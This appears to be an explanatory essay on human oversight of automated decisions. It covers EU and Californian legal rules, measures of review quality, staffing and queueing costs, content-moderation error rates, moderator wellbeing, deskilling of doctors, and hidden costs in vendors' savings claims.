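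Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to tighten the rules again. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (UK Parliament, 2026), a summary of the committee's September report, states that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not enough. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, reports the committee's argument that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the machine's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must also have the power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's proposals are not law, and its standard of independence would be hard to meet wherever reviewers see the machine's label first.

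### What overseers must be able to do under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act starts from the design of the system. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the rule, under which the company that supplies a high-risk system must make it possible for overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
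- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties concern what overseers are able to do. A supplier could probably comply by providing an override button, a good manual and a clear display, even if reviewers approved every wrong label. The duty on automation bias looks especially weak, because it requires only that reviewers can stay aware of the problem, and planted errors misled even the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

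Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong, and each checker accepts 20% of wrong matches and rejects 5% of right ones. One checker would let through 20 wrong matches and reject 45 right ones, while two checkers whose errors were independent would let through four and reject about 88.

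If two people check a blurred photograph that the machine has called a match, their errors probably would not be independent, since both see the same image and know the machine's result. Checking separately stops the second person from copying the first, but both may still follow the machine. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

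### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU's 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which include recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so a bank could keep using an old credit-scoring system indefinitely without complying. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a benefits office's old fraud classifier, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

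The amendments also allow the European Commission to limit Article 14 for some products if other EU law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these products by 2 August 2027, and they could include mammography software.

Suppliers still have little detailed guidance on what would satisfy the rule. A company that follows the EU's official technical standards can presume it complies, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are still in development.

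### Two Californian rules

California has a more specific rule for health insurance. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Batch sign-offs like those reported at Cigna would not meet this standard. But the law sets no minimum reading time, so a regulator would need the insurer's records to prove a breach.

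The state privacy agency's regulations define human involvement in employment, lending and some other significant decisions. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. A manager who only glances at red scores would fail the second requirement, even with full authority over the decision. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses software to make these decisions without such a reviewer will have to notify people beforehand and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a human.

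### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The 2025 EDPS paper, which does not offer a legal interpretation, lists assumptions that make oversight look safer than it is. One is that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. It will do so only if its designers have built in a way to recognise those cases and pass them on.

A decision may be effectively automated even when a person has the last word. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS proposes that when reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and supervise it accordingly. This proposal resembles the SCHUFA ruling but applies to an organisation's own staff.

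People who oversee a system may also lack the authority to change anything. When the English exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

### Green's case against oversight policies

If these assumptions fail, a legal requirement for human oversight may do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and argued that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which most research suggests people cannot do reliably. Twenty of the 41 documents restricted only decisions made by "solely" automated means.

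Green's larger complaint is that human review makes a faulty classifier look acceptable without making it accurate. An agency that could not defend letting the classifier cut off benefits on its own can defend it by pointing to the official who approves each case. When the system harms somebody, the vendor and the agency's managers can blame that official, who may have had half a minute to read the file.

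Green would still allow algorithms and human oversight, but would first require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency would then have to publish the justification and win approval through a democratic public review. It should not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a human reviewer.

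The evidence on officials is more mixed than Green makes it sound. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made worse decisions when they overruled the algorithm, but child protection teams in Colorado seem to have done well with a risk score. This difference strengthens the case for testing each proposed arrangement, because a general rule requiring human involvement would treat both groups alike.

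Cost is a more serious difficulty. Few agencies could run a trial as large as Colorado's, and even that trial produced only fragile evidence of benefit. For less money, an agency could plant known errors among past cases and count how many the future reviewers catch. This test cannot measure harm to children, but it would show whether the review process catches almost no errors.

Green's proposal also puts the burden of proof only on the new system. Officials who decide without an algorithm don't have to show that they decide well, and if they decide worse than the new system would, delaying it also harms people. An approval process should therefore compare the proposed arrangement with current practice. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has recommended prior approval for AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, which is similar to Green's second stage.

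### Accountability and a hearing

Human review may be worthwhile even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Crick cites Crootof and colleagues, who observe that people in these systems may be there to justify decisions, take responsibility for them or slow them down, as well as to correct errors. Green accepts part of this argument, citing Binns's view that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context.

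Suppose a benefits office stops payments to people who miss two interviews, and a claimant missed both because her child was in hospital. The classifier has correctly recorded two missed interviews, but no reference label can settle whether the rule should excuse her. She needs an official with the power to decide, who will listen to her and give reasons she can challenge in court. That review is valuable to her even if the office's measured error rate stays the same.

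This is a good reply to the claim that oversight is pointless unless it improves accuracy, but it does not justify rubber-stamping. If an official approves 500 cases an hour, claimants know whom to complain about but have not had a hearing. Naming an official can also help managers shift blame onto that person, as Green fears. The GDPR partly guards against this by making the organisation responsible for complying with its principles and being able to prove it, though an employer can still discipline the reviewer.

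The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often less able than the developers to find faults in the systems.

### What a regulator could measure

None of the laws described here sets a minimum quality for human review, but a regulator could measure that quality from an organisation's logs and a sample of its cases.

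Time per case is the easiest measure, though averages can mislead. Suppose the manager in the ICO's example spends three minutes each on 200 green applications, one minute each on 300 amber ones and three seconds each on 500 red ones. The average is 56 seconds, which suggests that the manager read the applications, but half of them got only three seconds. A regulator should therefore ask for the times of rejections separately. A short time is not always a bad sign, since radiologists read many mammograms in under half a minute.

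The override rate is the share of the machine's labels that reviewers change. A rate of zero over thousands of difficult cases is a reason to investigate, but a higher rate does not show that the review works. The table shows three imaginary offices that each review 10,000 labels, 500 of which are wrong.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels overridden | 400 | 400 | 10 |
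| Wrong labels corrected | 300 | 20 | 10 |
| Correct labels spoiled | 100 | 380 | 0 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 75% | 5% | 100% |
| Wrong labels after review | 300 | 860 | 490 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate of 4%, but Office B's overrides are no better than random and leave more errors than the machine made. Office C's reviewers are right every time they intervene, but they miss 490 of the 500 errors.

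The regulator therefore needs someone to determine the correct label for each case in a random sample of overrides and another of accepted labels, without seeing what the machine or the reviewer decided. For Office A, 200 overrides would be enough to estimate the share that were correct to within about six percentage points. The accepted labels need a larger sample because, as in an elusion test, errors among them are rare. Finding 21 errors in a sample of 1,000 would imply between about 125 and 305 errors among Office A's 9,600 accepted labels.

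## What human review costs

Every case that a person checks takes paid working time, and so does every sample that a regulator asks for. An organisation can estimate how many reviewers it needs each day from four quantities besides the number of cases:

reviewers = (cases per day × share reviewed × readers per case × seconds per reading) / (3,600 × productive hours per reviewer)

If a system handles a million cases a day and sends 2% of them to people, they have 20,000 cases to review each day. At 60 seconds each, the reviews take 333 hours, or a day's work for 48 reviewers with seven productive hours each.

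| Arrangement | Hours per day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% reviewed, 60 seconds, one reader | 333 | 48 |
| 5% reviewed | 833 | 120 |
| Three minutes per case | 1,000 | 143 |
| Two readers per case | 667 | 96 |
| All three changes together | 5,000 | 715 |

The changes multiply, so three modest-looking decisions increase the staff fifteenfold. If the two readers disagree on a tenth of the 20,000 cases, and a third person needs three minutes to settle each one, adjudication takes another 14 reviewers. The table counts people at work on a given day. If the system runs all year and each employee works 220 days, the office has to employ about 80 people to have 48 on duty.

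Time per case is the easiest figure to get wrong. A manager who times staff on ordinary cases will underestimate it, because a review band selects the difficult ones. Showing reviewers the machine's label doesn't necessarily save time. The annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment took longer with suggestions than without them.

### The price of a label

LLM labels are usually far cheaper than human ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of using each to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Online workers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 for $28, or about 0.1 cents each, and classifiers trained on its labels did better than those trained on the human ones.

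The human price was low because the workers earned £9 an hour and spent less than 12 seconds on each judgement. The LLM price leaves out the cost of testing GPT-5.2's labels. For that test, the researchers needed 1,200 comments that had each been labelled by several people. Labelling them took more than half of all the human judgements and cost about $220. Adding that sum and a $6 filtering step brings the LLM total to about $256. Somebody with ten million comments could spread the cost of the test over many more labels.

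Two other studies compare the prices of different labellers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares ways of labelling a text's opinions about particular features of a product or service. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) is about whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several.

| Task | Labeller | Price per item |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile comments | Online workers, mostly one per comment | $0.083 |
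| Hostile comments | GPT-5.2 | $0.001 |
| Opinions about features | Three online workers | £0.41 |
| Opinions about features | GPT-5.2 Pro (estimate) | $0.36 |
| Opinions about features | Self-hosted LLM (upper estimate) | $0.0025 |
| Meaning of "they" | Online workers | $0.41, or $0.93 if usable |
| Meaning of "they" | Local students | $0.69 |

The pronoun researchers had to pay every online worker but kept only some workers' answers. This more than doubled the price of a usable label and made the students cheaper than the online workers. The price of an LLM label depends mostly on the model. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per label, a factor of 14,000, and recommends the cheaper models wherever their results are good enough.

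These figures don't apply to specialists. A doctor or lawyer who charges $100 an hour and needs three minutes per case costs $5 a label, 60 times the price of labeling a comment.

### Queues and delay

Reviewers who are busy all the time look efficient, but cases arrive irregularly, and a reviewer with no spare time cannot catch up after a busy spell. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is

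time per case × u/(1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. If cases take a minute on average, the wait is four minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, nine minutes at 90%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

A large team that shares one queue keeps waits much shorter, because somebody is always about to finish a case. The 48 reviewers above are busy more than 99% of the time, yet in the same model the average wait is only about two and a half minutes. The advantage disappears when the organisation splits its staff by language or speciality, because a case in Maltese, for example, must then wait for the only reviewer who reads the language.

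The bigger danger for a large team is a surge. The 48 reviewers can handle 20,160 cases a day and normally receive 20,000. If a riot or a faulty software update doubles the number for one day, they fall about 20,000 cases behind. They can then clear only 160 of those a day, so the backlog lasts about four months. With 53 reviewers it would last about nine days. But the five extra reviewers have little to do on an ordinary day, so their jobs are an obvious place to cut costs.

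The harm from a delay depends on what happens to the case in the meantime. If a post stays up until somebody reviews it and most of its readers see it in the first ten hours, correctly removing it after 12 hours prevents little harm. If the platform hides posts until somebody reviews them, a delay keeps innocent authors' posts hidden for longer. Hospitals can have software move scans with suspected bleeding to the top of the reading list, but patients whose bleeding the software misses then wait longer than before.

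TikTok reviews 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today. About one item in nine waits longer than a day, and the figure does not separate threats of violence from insults.

### Content moderation at scale

On a large platform, software screens posts, removes some at once and sends others to moderators. The moderators decide whether a post breaks a rule and which one. An author who disagrees with a removal can appeal to the platform. In the EU, the Digital Services Act also lets users take the dispute to an independent settlement body. According to the European Commission, platforms must publish figures on their moderation, including the error rates of their automated systems.

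Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and that software removed 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argued that human review can never keep pace with automated decisions. This is too strong for removals but much more convincing for posts that stay up. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision. At 30 seconds each, checking all 98 million automated removals would take about 900 more full-time moderators, a quarter of TikTok's current EU staff. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports 175 million removals worldwide in that quarter, about 0.5% of everything uploaded. Reviewing every upload for 30 seconds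 would take about 640,000 moderators.

Platforms' published error rates are hard to use. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the EU's common format, which cover the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
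| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's software can miss almost half of the violations and still have an accuracy that rounds up to 100%, because violations are rare. YouTube's figures, taken literally, mean that software that flagged nothing would be about as accurate as YouTube's. They probably reflect how YouTube defined recall more than how well its software works. TikTok's recall equals the share of violating content that TikTok dealt with automatically in the same period, 93.8% according to Social Media Today. If TikTok used that share as its recall, the figure leaves out every violation that both the software and the moderators missed.

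Platforms also file a record of each restriction in a public EU database, and these records often conflict with the platforms' own reports. YouTube's report lists about 30 million actions it took against users' content on its own initiative, while the database lists 170,000. X marked nearly all its database records as involving no automation, yet it supposedly acted on the content the day it appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

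Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions under the DSA, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). Outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed in the first half of 2025. As with health insurance, these rates cover only the decisions people challenged, so they are not overall error rates. At one minute per appeal, reviewing all 165 million would take 2.75 million hours of human work.

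### What the work does to moderators

If TikTok's precision figure is right, about 2.4% of its automated removals are mistakes. A moderator who checked them all would see about 40 real violations for every wrongly removed video, so more review exposes moderators to more violence and abuse.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. Almost a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Those who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. Half of those who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. The high response rate makes it unlikely that only the worst affected answered. However, the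 moderators were surveyed only once, and there was no comparison group in other jobs. Moderators also judged for themselves what counted as distressing, so people who were already unwell may have reported more exposure.

The evidence that protective measures work is weak so far. Facebook lets moderators blur images or turn them greyscale. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 309 online workers to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, in original, blurred or greyscale form. Mood, anxiety and unwanted memories of the images were about the same in all three groups. People who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may be why blurring didn't help. In a second experiment, participants chose the format. Mood and anxiety again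 changed by similar amounts, and 70% preferred the original images. Both experiments lasted a single short session, so they cannot rule out a benefit over months of work.

Training and counselling are harder to judge. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, who were offered resilience training during paid hours. Secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, did not rise significantly, and burnout rose slightly. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, the researchers work for TaskUs, and only 131 moderators had results for the last period. Those 131 had started with lower stress scores than the others (20.2 compared with about 21.8, on a scale from 10 to 50), so some of the worst affected may have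 dropped out. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their employer's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma than those who didn't, but their general distress was not significantly different.

These measures also take working time. If each of the 48 reviewers spends one of the seven productive hours on training or recovery, the office needs 56 reviewers to do the same work.

Lawsuits have put a monetary value on some of the harm. A Spanish court attributed a moderator's mental illness to the work, and Meta settled a case accusing it of failing to protect moderators. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that 30 former moderators in Kenya are claiming 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, describes a continuing dispute in Nairobi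 over who is accountable for such harm.

Cutting review staff can also lead to lawsuits. The outsourcing company Telus laid off 2,062 workers in Barcelona in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. A minority union has asked a court to cancel the redundancies, alleging they were retaliation against workers who exercised their rights, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The main unions had agreed to the redundancy package.

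### Loss of skill

People who work with a machine every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. According to Sánchez, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres and 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

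This was an observational study, so the patients whom doctors examined without AI after its arrival may have differed from the earlier ones. The season or a longer trend could also have affected the rate, and Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, add that doctors may have made less effort. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, so a change in attention seems at least as likely.

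A newer Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI was introduced, 26.7% with it, and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases.

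For the experienced doctors, the interval still allows a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial does not rule out a loss smaller than the one in the Polish study. The trial also tested a different situation, because the AI didn't help these doctors find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden any loss. Together, the two studies make loss of skill in colonoscopy a reasonable concern but not an established effect.

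Gan and Gan explain why an organisation might deliberately let its reviewers' skills decline. When an automated checker is good, more skilled reviewers catch few additional errors, so practice looks like a waste of money. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with a weaker checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a better checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. On these numbers, the better checker still catches more errors overall unless it is out of action more than about 19% of the time. But the higher average offers little reassurance if the checker fails on the day of an attack or without anyone noticing.

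Rebuilding skill takes time. If an organisation loses 10% of its capability each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, Gan and Gan calculate that it must start with 37% more capability than the minimum it needs. Some regulators require regular practice for this reason. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator who works too few shifts in a quarter must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty.

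Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities needed to oversee it, because approving routine output gives people little practice in critical judgement. They recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep some work that preserves their expertise. Their paper concerns AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and they base their argument on earlier research without testing the remedies. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic model, treats keeping people in practice as an investment that reduces output now but helps when the AI fails.

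Practising unaided judgement need not take reviewers much extra time. An organisation already needs people to label random audit samples without seeing the machine's answer. If its regular reviewers take turns doing this, they get practice while producing the labels needed to measure the machine's errors. The samples will contain few positives when the category is rare, so reviewers would also need to practise on some past cases with known answers.

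### What savings claims leave out

Skipping human review can cost more than doing it. Michigan's $20 million settlement over automated fraud findings comes to about $585 for each of the roughly 34,000 wrong findings. Paying an official $50 an hour to spend an hour on each of the 40,195 automated findings would have cost about $2 million. That review would have had to be better than the one agency staff gave the other cases, 44% of which were also wrong. Missed cases also harm people, who seldom have a way to recover their losses. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's independent dispute bodies, reviewed 1,400 decisions in which platforms had left up reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026).

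Most savings claims compare the price of a machine label with the price of a human label and leave out related work such as appeals. The table gives invented but plausible yearly costs for a benefits office that sorts 100,000 letters. Staff cost $40 an hour and need three minutes per letter, and an appeal takes half an hour.

| | Staff read every letter | Classifier with 20% review |
|---|---|---|
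| Machine labels | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reading letters | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Validation: 3,000 letters, two readers | $0 | $12,000 |
| Adjudication: 450 disagreements, 15 minutes each | $0 | $4,500 |
| Audit: 500 letters a month | $0 | $12,000 |
| Appeals: 1,000 or 2,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Training and practice | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $230,000 | $124,500 |

The office saves 46%, although a vendor could advertise a saving of 99.5% by comparing $1,000 with $200,000. A 46% saving is a good reason to use the classifier. A larger office would save more, because validation costs about the same for a million letters as for 100,000. But a change of model or form would require new validation, and the saving would disappear if appeals rose above about 7,300 a year.

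Small savings in staff time can be hard to turn into money. Replacing one of the two readers of each mammogram would free less than 5% of Norwegian breast radiologists' hours, and a hospital cannot cut its payroll just because each radiologist has slightly less work.

The table also covers only what the office pays. If each of the 1,000 extra appellants spends three hours finding documents and writing letters, that adds up to 3,000 hours, more than twice the 1,300 hours staff spend reading the reviewed letters and the audit sample.
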